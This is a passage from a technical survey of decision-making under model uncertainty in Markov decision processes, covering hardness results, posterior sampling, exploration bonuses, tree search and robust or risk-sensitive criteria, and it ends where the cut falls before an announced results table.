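Even the memoryless problem is NP-hard. A construction in Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, shows why. It uses 3-SAT, one of the standard NP-complete problems. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each a list of three conditions joined by "or", where a condition is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. An example with two clauses is

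(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or d)

The construction has one state for each variable, visited in order, and two actions in each state, "true" and "false". It has one model for each clause. In a clause's model, an action that satisfies the clause ends the process with a reward of 1. Any other action moves the process to the next variable, or ends it with no reward if no variables are left.

A memoryless policy picks one action in each state, so it is equivalent to an assignment. Suppose it makes a and b true, and c and d false. It succeeds at once in the first model, because a is true, but in the second it passes through all four variables and fails. If it made d true as well, it would succeed in both.

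Each clause can be satisfied on its own, so the optimal value in every model is 1. A policy has zero regret in every model exactly when its assignment satisfies the whole formula. An algorithm that always found a policy that minimizes the maximum regret could therefore solve 3-SAT, so finding such a policy is NP-hard.

The value of 1 is correct only without discounting, but Lutz and colleagues define their problem with a discount factor below 1. Under discounting, satisfying a clause at its third variable is worth less than satisfying it at its first, so even a satisfying assignment can have positive regret. The proof works again if the reward for success at the i-th variable is 1/γ^(i−1), which makes every success worth exactly 1 at the start.

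The same construction applies to the Bayesian problem. If the m models have equal weights of 1/m and there is no discounting, a policy earns 1 in each model whose clause it satisfies and 0 in the others, so its posterior mean value is the fraction of clauses satisfied. The best memoryless policy has a mean value of 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so finding that policy is NP-hard.

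Memory does not help here. If the process reaches d, it must have passed through a, b and c without success, and the policy itself chose the actions taken there. A deterministic policy thus has only one possible history when it reaches d, and it takes one fixed action there, just as a memoryless policy would. The posterior changes along the way, since reaching b after setting a to true rules out the first model, but the policy's designer can foresee this before the process starts. Randomising doesn't help either, because the value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic policies. The Bayes-optimal policy thus has the same value as the best memoryless one and is also NP-hard to find.

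This holds even though the models are few enough to list, one per clause, and every transition is certain once the model is known. With such models the Bayes-optimal problem is also no harder than NP. A fixed policy produces only one history in each model, so with m models it needs instructions for at most m histories. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for worst-case value. It also reports that when transitions within the models can be random, finding the best worst-case value is PSPACE-complete for policies with memory, as is finding the best posterior mean value.

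Even a nearly optimal policy can be intractable to find. If each clause contains three different variables, choosing every action by a coin flip satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the optimum for all such formulas. The same limit therefore applies to algorithms that look for policies with high posterior mean value in problems with many models.

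### Certifying and building sets of policies

If one good policy is hard to find, a decision-maker might prepare several and choose among them later. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a given set of memoryless policies covers the possible models, and how to find the best set of a given size. It puts no prior on the models and considers a continuous range of transition probabilities. The regret of a set in a model is the regret of its best member in that model, and the set's score is its largest regret over all models in the range.

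Certifying a set means checking that this score stays within a given limit. Engelen and colleagues show that this problem is complete for the class "for all reals". Problems in this class ask whether given polynomial equations and inequalities hold for every choice of real numbers, such as whether x² − 4x + 4 is at least 0 for every x. In certification, the unknown transition probabilities take the place of x, and the condition to check is that some member of the set does well enough whatever they are. The class lies within PSPACE, and its complete problems are at least as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment.

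The worst model may lie between the extreme ones, so checking only the extremes is not enough. Suppose a set contains two policies, one that wins a prize of 1 with probability p and one that wins it with probability 1 − p, and a third policy outside the set earns 0.8 for certain. If p is 0 or 1, one of the two policies in the set is certain to win, so the set has no regret. If p is 0.5, both are worth 0.5 and the regret is 0.3. With many unknown probabilities, the worst case may lie anywhere in a large space. Engelen and colleagues prove that certifying a set is this hard even when the rows vary independently, the process has no loops and no policy randomises.

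Loops make it difficult even to compare two policies. In one example, the gap between two policies' values is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown transition probability. The gap is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. The square root appears because one of the policies can return to the uncertain transition. In larger problems, certifying a policy can require comparing a sum of many such square roots with a whole number, a task with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

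Building the best set adds another quantifier, because the question is whether there exist policies that keep regret within the limit for all models. Engelen and colleagues show that this problem is complete for the corresponding class, "there exist reals such that for all reals", when the transition probabilities in different rows may be linked. For independent rows, they prove that finding even a single policy is hard, but leave the exact difficulty open.

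Certification is easy when the posterior is a finite list of models. A computer can find the optimal value in each model, evaluate every policy in the set, and compute the largest regret. It can just as easily average each policy's values using the posterior weights and choose the one with the highest average. Finding good policies to put in the set remains NP-hard, because the 3-SAT construction already applies to a set containing one policy.

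### Cases that remain tractable

The previous section showed that the problem is tractable when rows are independent and no run can use the same row twice, because the optimal policy in the mean model is then Bayes-optimal. The 3-SAT construction also has no loops, but its rows are dependent. Learning that the action at a did not satisfy the clause changes the probabilities at b, c and d. This dependence makes the problem hard even without loops.

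Hardness proofs based on linked rows do not settle the case of independent Dirichlet rows with loops, the most common textbook posterior. Some problems of this kind are easy, such as the discounted bandit problem, in which the decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with separate unknown payoffs and nothing else changes. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that it is optimal to compute an index for each option separately and choose the option with the highest index.

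A short list of models also helps, but the problem remains hard even with two. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, note that approximating the best worst-case probability of success is NP-hard even for two models without loops. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, extend this to the Bayesian problem by proving that the best worst-case value equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all possible starting weights on the models. With two models, a single number describes the weights, and a search needs to try only a few values. A fast method for computing Bayes-optimal values would therefore also compute worst-case values quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

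This result concerns algorithms that must deliver any precision the user asks for, however fine. For moderate precision, a short list of models is manageable. Bordais and Raskin show that small changes in the weights on the models change the Bayes-optimal value only slightly, so a planner can round the weights as it goes. Suppose there are two models and 20 periods, rewards are never negative, and their total never exceeds 1. Rounding the weight to the nearest thousandth after each transition adds an error of at most 0.0005 per step, or 0.01 in total, and the planner needs only 1,001 possible weights for each state and period. For any fixed number of models, the work grows as a power of the horizon and of the precision, but the power rises with each model added. With five models, a grid of thousandths has about 42 billion points.

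Evidence also tends to shorten the list of candidate models. Bordais and Raskin prove that if the process often passes through state-action pairs where the models differ, the weight of at least one model will almost certainly fall close to zero. A planner can then drop that model with little loss. Bordais and Raskin use this result to approximate the best probability of achieving a long-run goal over an infinite horizon, a task that is undecidable for general POMDPs. Their method needs only polynomial memory if the transition probabilities have small denominators, though it can still take exponential time.

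Some questions are easier than finding the best value, such as whether a policy can succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this question can be answered in polynomial time for any fixed number of models. The weights on the models do not matter as long as none is zero, because the average success probability can approach 1 only if the success probability in every model does too.

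Worst-case hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but it is weak evidence about a typical problem from a workshop or a nature reserve, because most real problems do not resemble difficult logical formulas. Chadès and colleagues timed several solvers on two versions of a conservation problem. On the version with 81 observable states and 2 models, an exact solver that used the visible state planned 4 steps ahead in 0.6 seconds, while a solver that treated the whole state as hidden took 704 seconds. The other version had only 2 observable states but 4 models, and even the better exact solver needed 107 seconds to plan 5 steps ahead. The versions differed in other ways too, but the results fit the grid calculation, in which extra models increase computation far more than extra states do.

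*Fast-Tracking Stationary MOMDPs for Adaptive Management Problems* (Péron et al., 2017) reports that solvers for hidden-model problems converge very slowly on all but trivial cases. It gives a polynomial-time method for computing a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value. The bound is exact when one model has all the weight and, under further assumptions, a good approximation when one model has nearly all of it. Starting two existing approximate solvers from this bound made them considerably faster. The bound is least informative when several models are still plausible, which is also when learning is most useful.

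## Guarantees for agents that keep learning

Since the Bayes-optimal policy is intractable in general, an agent that learns as it acts usually has to approximate it. It can draw one model from the posterior and plan as if that model were true, add a reward for unfamiliar actions to the mean model, or search ahead through simulated futures. Researchers have proved guarantees for all of these methods, but some proofs compare the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy and others with the optimal policy for the true model.

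### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling divides time into episodes of fixed length, and the environment resets before each one. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model at random from the posterior and computes that model's optimal policy. It follows this policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior with what it observed. W. R. Thompson proposed the idea for clinical trials in 1933, and M. J. Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000. The method takes little computation because the agent solves only one ordinary MDP per episode.

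In the two-round problem from earlier, a known option pays 0.5 and an unknown one pays 1 with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.8. If each round is an episode, the agent has a one-half chance of drawing the better model in the first round, and it tries the unknown option if it does. Before the second round, it draws again from the posterior updated on the first result. It earns 0.99 on average over the two rounds, compared with 1.05 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 1.00 for always taking the known option.

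The case for posterior sampling rests on longer runs. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, bound its Bayesian regret, which is its regret against the true model's optimal policy, averaged over the prior. For S states, A actions, episodes of τ steps, T steps in total and rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret is at most a constant times

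τ S √(A T log(SAT))

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. It also limits how far the agent can fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy, because that policy cannot earn more than an agent that knows the model.

The proof relies on the fact that, given everything observed so far, the true model and the drawn model have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret in an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the drawn model and its value in the true one. That difference is large only if the two models disagree about state-action pairs that the policy visits, and each visit supplies data that brings them closer. After n visits to a pair, the error in its transition probabilities is of order √(S/n). Adding these errors over T steps and SA pairs gives S√(AT), and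 each error can affect the rewards of up to τ steps.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) improves the rate to √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors, for K episodes of H steps. The 2013 rate is S√(AH³K), so with 100 states the new one is ten times smaller. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate, and this one holds even if the transition probabilities differ between steps of an episode and the prior correlates the rows.

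### What the regret bound leaves out

A rate describes how regret behaves as the number of episodes grows, so it guarantees little about a short run. Regret over T steps can never exceed T, the most the agent could earn, so a bound is informative only when it is below T. In a problem with three states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, the bound that Osband and colleagues give, with their constant, falls below T only after about 833,000 steps, or 83,000 episodes. The correct figure is several times larger, because their proof drops a factor of 2 when evaluating an integral. The method may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

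The other limitation is in the method itself, because the agent plans as if the drawn model were certainly true. It therefore never acts to gain information, and explores only because the drawn model is sometimes wrong. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) uses a construction that shows how much reward this can lose. In a simplified version, one of 100 boxes gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent opens it, and the others give nothing. The agent can also spend a round reading a label that identifies the right box. Reading the label earns nothing, so it is not optimal in any of the 100 models, and posterior sampling never does it. The agent opens one box after another and earns 2.1 on average in 20 rounds, while the Bayes-optimal policy reads the label first and earns 19.

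The search wastes only 49.5 rounds on average, so the difference would hardly matter over 10,000 rounds. Osband and colleagues describe posterior sampling as "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation of this".

### Exploration bonuses

Planning in the mean model gives no value to learning, but an agent can restore some of that value by hand. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, give every state-action pair an extra reward of

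β / (1 + n)

where n is the total of the pair's Dirichlet parameters, so that it counts both real observations and those implied by the prior. The agent solves the mean model with these extra rewards, takes one action, updates the counts and solves again.

The theorem assumes independent Dirichlet rows and known rewards between 0 and 1. The agent plans H steps ahead with β = 2H², and stops updating a row once n exceeds 4H³/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, its value over the next H steps is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps, of order

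(S A H⁶ / ε²) log(SA/δ)

One more observation shifts the mean probabilities in a row by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. This limits how much the agent could gain by learning during the next H steps, and the bonus is large enough to cover that gain. The value computed with bonuses is therefore never below the Bayes-optimal value. If the agent mostly visits familiar state-action pairs, the bonuses are tiny, so its real performance must be close to the computed value. Otherwise, it collects data on unfamiliar pairs, which can happen only a limited number of times before they become familiar.

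With three states, two actions, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula again gives a large number of steps, about 29 million before multiplying by an unstated constant. A pair with n = 3 would start with a bonus of 50, although no real reward exceeds 1. Kolter and Ng acknowledge that much smaller values of β work better in practice.

An agent can be close to Bayes-optimal and still never find the best policy for the true model. Kolter and Ng prove that any bonus shrinking faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action has been tried, can leave an agent choosing an inferior action forever. Suppose an unknown option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and a known one gives slightly less than 0.75. After 100 trials, the standard error of the unknown option's average reward is 0.043. A bonus of 1/(1 + n) is then only 0.01, too small to offset a run of bad luck, while a bonus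 of 1/√n would still be 0.1. If bad luck makes the agent switch to the known option, it receives no further data that could correct the mistake.

The Bayes-optimal policy can also settle permanently on the wrong action. This still maximizes expected reward under the posterior, because further trials may lose more reward than they are expected to gain within the planning horizon.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, aim for the true model's optimal policy instead. Their agent does not add a bonus to the estimated reward r but plans with a weighted average,

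(1 − P) r + P E

where E measures the remaining uncertainty about a state-action pair and P is E divided by its maximum. When a pair is unfamiliar, the agent largely ignores its estimated reward, which is unreliable at that stage. As data accumulate, the weight moves back to r.

Ma and Lee first set E to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, and estimate the model from observed frequencies. With high probability, regret over T steps is then at most of order

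√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A / (1 − γ)²

ignoring logarithms. They extend the result to a class of priors under which uncertainty falls at the rate 1/√n, including Dirichlet priors on transitions combined with normal priors on mean rewards. Unlike the bounds for posterior sampling, this one holds for each fixed model and not just on average over the prior. It matches the best possible rate once T exceeds roughly S³A/(1 − γ), which is 500 million steps for 100 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99. Ma and Lee also show that a prior which treats the variance of rewards as unknown can break a condition that their proof needs. If rewards barely vary, the measured uncertainty can vanish too early.

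Both theorems are also less useful to anyone managing a single real system, because they measure performance at each step from the state the agent has already reached. An agent that wipes out a fish stock, and then does as well as anyone could without fish, counts as near-optimal from then on. The mistake adds at most R/(1 − γ) to regret, where R is the largest reward per step, but that may be the fishery's entire value. Learning in episodes that each start afresh would limit the damage, but few managers can restart their system.

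### Tree search over sampled models

Tree search comes closest to solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP directly. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, build a tree whose root is the current belief state and whose branches are possible sequences of actions and next states. The agent grows the tree through many simulations before each real action:

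1. Draw one model from the posterior and keep it for the whole simulation.
2. Move down the tree. At each node choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / N_a), where Q is the action's average return so far, N counts visits to the node, N_a counts how often the search chose the action there, and c is a constant. Draw the next state from the sampled model.
3. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a node and continue with a simple default policy until discounting makes later rewards negligible.
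4. Use the rewards collected to update the average return of every action taken in the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes the real result, updates its posterior and searches again.

The method never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, but each node still ends up with the right posterior. For example, the machine survives each period with probability 0.5 or 1, and the two are equally likely. Of 1,200 simulations that run it, about 600 use each model. About 300 of the simulations using 0.5 and all 600 of those using 1 survive the first period, so two thirds of the simulations that reach the "survived once" node use a survival probability of 1, the same fraction that Bayes' rule gives.

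Drawing a new model at every step would lose this effect and reproduce the mean model. The way the tree search chooses actions also matters. It uses averages over all simulations that reached the same node, whatever their models, whereas posterior sampling picks the best action for the drawn model. In the box problem, reading the label leads to 100 different nodes, and at each node one particular box gives the reward in every simulation. With enough simulations, the search finds that reading the label is worth 19.

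The search ignores discounted rewards smaller than ε. Guez and colleagues prove that if c is large enough, for example above R/(1 − γ), the value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, simulations run for 44 steps and the final error is at most 0.1.

Because the comparison is with the Bayes-optimal value from the current belief state, the result applies even to an agent that has only one short run. But the guarantee assumes unlimited computation. The bias shrinks like log N/N once the number of simulations N is large enough, but the theorem doesn't bound how large N must be. Under standard conjectures, a modest bound that held for every problem would contradict the hardness results above. In practice, the method saves computation mainly because each simulation can sample only the transition rows it visits.

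### When more planning is worth its cost

Dimitrakakis's bounds on the Bayes-optimal value limit how much an agent can lose by ending its search early. If L is the lower bound, given by the policy the agent already has, and U is the upper bound, more planning can gain at most U − L. The agent should stop if the extra computing and delay would outweigh a gain of that size.

A wide gap is harder to interpret, because U assumes that the agent knows the true model. The gap is 1.09 for the machine that the firm can sell, even though more planning can add nothing there. In the two-round problem the gap is 0.30, and more planning can add only 0.05.

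Looking one step ahead narrows the gap between the bounds. In the two-round problem, the agent can compute the posterior after each possible first result and apply both bounds to the last round. Starting with the unknown option is then worth between 1.05 and 1.10, and starting with the known option is worth between 1.00 and 1.15. The Bayes-optimal value is the larger of the two, so it lies between 1.05 and 1.15, a gap of 0.10. Solving the last round exactly, instead of bounding its value, eliminates the gap.

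When the posterior covers infinitely many models, Dimitrakakis draws a sample of them, weights them equally and computes a memoryless policy by backward induction. Computation grows only linearly with the number of models. The paper's formula gives a sample size of 27,000 models to keep the error below a tenth of the largest possible value. However, the proof takes an error bound that holds for one fixed policy and applies it to a policy chosen using the same sample. To account for that choice, the sample size would also have to grow with the logarithm of the number of policies.

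A policy tends to look better on the models used to choose it than on others, so the agent should estimate L from newly drawn models. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.5 per cent of the largest possible value, whatever method produced the policy. Finding the optimal policy for each of these models also gives an estimate of U.

### When the prior is wrong

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it describes the agent's real prospects only if the prior is right. Tree search has a similar weakness, since with a wrong prior it converges to the best policy for the wrong beliefs. The bounds L and U are then wrong too, so a narrow gap between them is misleading.

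Posterior sampling keeps a weaker guarantee if the prior gives the true model too little probability but does not rule it out. Osband and colleagues show that if a family of models has prior probability w, the average regret within that family is at most the overall Bayesian regret divided by w. If the prior covers a finite list of models and gives one of them probability 0.01, the bound for that model is 100 times larger. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of the run's length, a run has to be more than 10,000 times as long before the bound is informative. Under a continuous prior, each individual model has probability zero, so the result covers only averages over a range of models.

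If the true model is not on the list, even unlimited data may not help. In the example with the known option at 0.5, suppose the unknown option pays with probability 0.45, but the list contains only 0.1 and 0.8. The data fit 0.8 better than 0.1, so the posterior moves towards 0.8. An agent using posterior sampling eventually takes the unknown option almost every time and loses an average of 0.05 a round indefinitely.

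Simchowitz and colleagues study the effect of a slightly wrong prior in bandit problems with H rounds, where the agent draws a new model every round and the options' mean rewards differ by at most B. They measure the error in the prior by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and correct priors give to the same set of models. Using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most 2H²εB, because in each round it changes the choice of action with an average probability of at most 2ε, and a single different choice can affect the rewards of the whole run. They state that the result extends almost unchanged to Bayesian POMDPs, which include MDPs with an unknown model.

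With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss over 10 rounds is at most 2 out of a possible 10. From 50 rounds on, the bound is at least as large as the total the agent could earn. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can actually grow with H² in the worst case. They use the box problem, changed so that the label itself has a small probability ε of being the best-paying option. An agent whose prior includes this possibility therefore tries the label occasionally and discovers the right box. An agent whose prior leaves it out never tries the label, and loses about εH²/2 if there are many more boxes than rounds and ε is far below 1/H.

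A policy that maximises posterior mean value is less sensitive to the prior. If rewards lie between 0 and B, replacing one prior with the other changes the average value of any fixed policy by at most BHε. Under the right prior, the best policy for the wrong prior therefore has an average value at most 2BHε below the optimum. With H = 50 rounds, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most 1. The same argument applies to the best memoryless policy and to the best policy on any fixed list.

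Exploration bonuses have their own weakness because their size depends on the prior. In Kolter and Ng's formula, a prior worth 1,000 observations cuts the starting bonus to about β/1,000. If that prior is wrong, the agent has a poor model and little reason to test it. Ma and Lee prove that their method can fail in the same way. With two options and a confidently wrong prior, the agent has a positive probability of staying with the inferior option forever. Kawaguchi and Sato's *Prior-Free Exploration Bonus for and beyond Near Bayes-Optimal Behavior* proposes a bonus that gives nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour for a wider range of priors, but it too excludes badly wrong ones.

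A guarantee that holds for every possible model requires a different algorithm. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several that combine posterior sampling with optimism, meaning that the agent favours actions whose value could plausibly be high. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a near-optimal worst-case regret bound for one modified version of posterior sampling, in problems without episodes or discounting. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Optimism also seems to help when early data are misleading. In a simulation in *Reinforcement Learning* (Cowan, Katehakis and Pirutinsky, 2019), rigging the first 60 observations sharply raised the regret of posterior sampling but barely changed that of an optimistic policy.

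## Robust criteria computed from a posterior

A policy's value depends on the model, so a posterior over models gives each policy a distribution of values. The guarantees for learning agents mostly concerned the average of that distribution. But two policies with the same average can differ greatly in how low their values might be, and a planner who cares about this can rank policies by another summary of the distribution.

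### Five criteria applied to one machine

In the earlier example, the firm can either run the machine until it fails or sell it for 4. The survival probability is equally likely to be 0.5, which makes running worth 1.82, or 1, which makes running worth 10. The posterior mean value of running is 5.91, so a firm that maximises the mean runs the machine.

The percentile criterion ranks policies by the value they reach with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. Delage and Mannor studied it in 2010, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the best policy under it is NP-hard. At 90 per cent confidence the firm can count on only 1.82 from running the machine, so it sells. At 50 per cent confidence or less it can count on 10, so it runs the machine. The criterion does not depend on how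 bad the values below the percentile are, so at 50 per cent confidence the firm would run the machine even if the worse model meant a loss of 1,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging the worst part of the distribution. If the tail holds a fraction f of the probability, and f is at least 0.5, the tail average for running is

[0.5 × 1.82 + (f − 0.5) × 10] / f

This reaches 4 when f is about 0.68. A firm that averages over the worst 60 per cent gets 3.18 and sells, while one that averages over the worst 80 per cent gets 4.89 and runs.

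The two remaining criteria, worst-case value and largest regret, favour different choices. Selling has the higher worst-case value, 4 compared with 1.82 for running the machine. Running has the smaller largest regret, because it loses at most 2.18 against the best policy for the true model, while selling could lose 6. The firm can reduce its largest regret further by randomising. If it runs the machine with probability 0.73 and otherwise sells, its expected regret is 1.6 in both models.

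| Criterion | Run | Sell | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean value | 5.91 | 4 | Run |
| Value reached with 90% probability | 1.82 | 4 | Sell |
| Average of the worst 60% | 3.18 | 4 | Sell |
| Average of the worst 80% | 4.89 | 4 | Run |
| Worst case | 1.82 | 4 | Sell |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 2.18 | 6 | Run |

The posterior describes the firm's beliefs about the survival probability. To choose a row of the table, the firm must also decide how much weight to give bad models.

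The worst case and the largest regret do not depend on the posterior weights. If the higher survival probability had a weight of only 0.01, running the machine would have a mean value of 1.90, and the firm would still run it to minimise its largest regret. If that weight were 0.99, the firm would still sell if it chose by the worst case.

All five criteria also average over chance within each model. If the survival probability is 0.5, running is worth 1.82 on average, but half of such machines fail after one period and earn only 1. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) therefore uses two risk measures, an inner one for chance and an outer one for uncertainty about the model. Its example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent but does not know the income distribution. The inner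 measure averages over the poorest 5 per cent within each possible distribution, and the outer one averages those results over the worst half of the distributions. The planning step holds the posterior fixed and applies the outer measure again in every period. If both measures are plain averages, this is the same as planning in the mean model.

### From a posterior to a credible set

A Dirichlet posterior gives some density to every possible transition row, so a worst case over all models would be too pessimistic to be useful. The usual remedy is to take the worst case over a credible set, which is a set of models that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95 per cent. If a policy earns at least v in every model in a 95 per cent set, the posterior probability that it earns at least v is 95 per cent or more. The policy's worst case over the set is therefore a cautious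 estimate of the 5th percentile of its value under the posterior.

Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build such a set one row at a time. For each state-action pair, they draw many rows from the posterior and measure each draw's distance from the mean row as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They take the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The probability that at least one true row lies outside its set is then at most δ.

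With 20 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the set for each state-action pair can have at most a 0.00125 probability of missing the true transition probabilities. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws per pair, so at most one draw could lie outside such a set, and its radius would depend on the one or two most extreme draws.

Sets that use no prior are usually larger. The standard formula gives a radius of

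√[(2/n) log(SA2^S/δ)]

for a pair with n observations. In the same example, 100 observations of each pair give a radius of 0.64, when no two rows can be more than 2 apart. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would take about 4,100 observations of each pair.

### Why rectangular sets are convenient and too cautious

A set built row by row is rectangular, because its rows can vary independently. The worst-case value then has its own Bellman equation:

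V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where P(s, a) is the set of allowed rows. A computer can find the worst row for each pair separately, and the shrinking argument for ordinary MDPs still applies. For a given memoryless policy the same row is worst at every visit, so it makes no difference whether the true row stays fixed or an opponent can change it each time.

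Grand-Clément also covers a weaker form of rectangularity, in which only the rows for different states must vary independently. Worst-case planning remains efficient, but the best policy may have to randomise. Without any such structure, worst-case planning is NP-hard, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

The drawback is that the planner guards against combinations of rows that the posterior rules out. In the earlier example, a firm needs permits from two offices, one strict and one lenient, but does not know which is which. Its chance of getting both is 0.09 either way. A rectangular set also allows both offices to be strict, which lowers the worst case to 0.01. A firm that plans for that worst case would take a sure 0.05 instead of applying, although applying is better in every model it considers possible. Derman,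 Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in each position separately, even though some of those positions could never occur in the same game.

Even when the rows are independent, the planner assumes that every row takes its worst allowed value at once, which is far less likely than any single row doing so.

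### Fitting the set to the decision

Petrik and Russell point out that a credible set also guards against more than it needs to. It gives a valid lower bound for all policies and all possible values of the next states, but the planner needs a bound only for the policy it will use. In the machine problem, for example, only an overestimate of the survival probability could make the firm too optimistic about running the machine. The firm can therefore use its whole 5 per cent allowance for error on overestimates, whereas a set centred on the mean also guards against underestimates.

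With many states, the planner doesn't know in advance which errors matter, because the values of the states depend on the set. The method that Petrik and Russell propose, called RSVF, goes back and forth between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the value of each state.
2. For each state-action pair, use the posterior draws to find a level that the true average value of the next state reaches with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
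3. Build the smallest set of rows that includes, for every guess so far, at least one row at or below this level.
4. Solve the worst-case problem for these sets. Stop if the sets are also pessimistic enough for the new values, and otherwise add the new values to the list of guesses and repeat from step 2.

The resulting set only has to contain a row that is pessimistic enough, so it may well leave out the true row. The procedure may never terminate on its own, but the planner can stop it and use ordinary credible sets for the pairs that still fail the test.

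In a test with a single decision and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell simulated 200 datasets of each size and asked for bounds that hold 95 per cent of the time. RSVF's bounds failed about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, while bounds from ordinary credible sets never failed. In two full MDPs, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than credible sets, but neither method's bounds ever failed, so even RSVF's were more cautious than requested. They suspect that dropping rectangularity would help.

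### Which criteria have a Bellman equation

Worst-case planning over a rectangular set is efficient because each state's value can be computed from the values of the next states. Benyamine and colleagues ask which other criteria allow this recursion. They treat the model as random, which makes a policy's value random, and apply a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of values into one number. For a Bellman equation to hold, applying the measure one step at a time must give the same answer as applying it once to the policy's total value. They require this equality for every problem in which the transition probabilities from different states are independent and the possible models form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible models is also possible.

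Among measures that depend only on the distribution of values and never fall when all values rise, only the worst case and the best case have a Bellman equation if one model is true throughout. If the process draws a new model in every period, the mean also has one, which matches the earlier result that planning with a frozen posterior is the same as planning in the mean model.

The proof shows that a Bellman equation requires the measure of a sum of independent quantities to equal the sum of their measures, and the tail average lacks this property. Take two independent quantities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of the worst half is 0.25 for each, but 0.67 rather than 0.5 for their sum, because a high value of one often offsets a low value of the other.

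The mean does add up, but when the model is fixed it fails because of loops, as the machine example showed earlier.

Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of optimising the tail average as an open question, but the 3-SAT construction described earlier shows that the problem is NP-hard for linked rows. Every policy in that construction has a value of at most 1 in every model, so its tail average is 1 only if its value is 1 in all of them, however large the tail.

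A planner can still search for good policies directly, for instance by gradually adjusting a policy to improve its score on the criterion. It can also enlarge the state, or change the criterion so that it applies at each step.

### Nesting risk and learning

The Bayesian risk MDP combines the last two ideas. Lin, Ren and Zhou proposed it in 2022 for finite horizons, and Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to infinite ones. Written for rewards instead of costs, its Bellman equation is

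V(s, b) = max over a of ρ_b [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p_m(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The expression in brackets takes a different value in each model m, and ρ_b summarises those values using the current posterior b. If ρ_b is the mean, the result is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. If ρ_b is the average over the worst tail of those values, the policy is risk-averse about the model at every step but still adapts to new data, because b′ is the posterior after the next observation.

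Nesting can change the decision about the machine. With a tail of 60 per cent, both versions start with a weight of 5/6 on the lower survival probability. Under a single tail average over the whole run, that weight falls to 5/7 if the machine survives its first period. In the nested version, the firm takes the worst 60 per cent of its updated posterior after that survival, which gives the lower probability a weight of 5/9. Running is then worth 4.05 rather than 3.18, so the firm runs the machine instead of selling it.

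In other problems nesting makes the firm more cautious. With the two independent quantities above, averaging the worst half separately at each step gives a total of 0.5, compared with 0.67 for a single tail average of the sum. The nested value is hard to interpret because in general it isn't the tail average of what the policy will earn.

Lin and Zhou solve the problem approximately by keeping a finite set of posteriors, interpolating between them, and adding new ones until upper and lower bounds on the optimal value are close. They tested the method on a path-planning problem in which the planner estimates unknown parameters from data. The table shows costs over 200 simulated datasets of each size, so lower is better.

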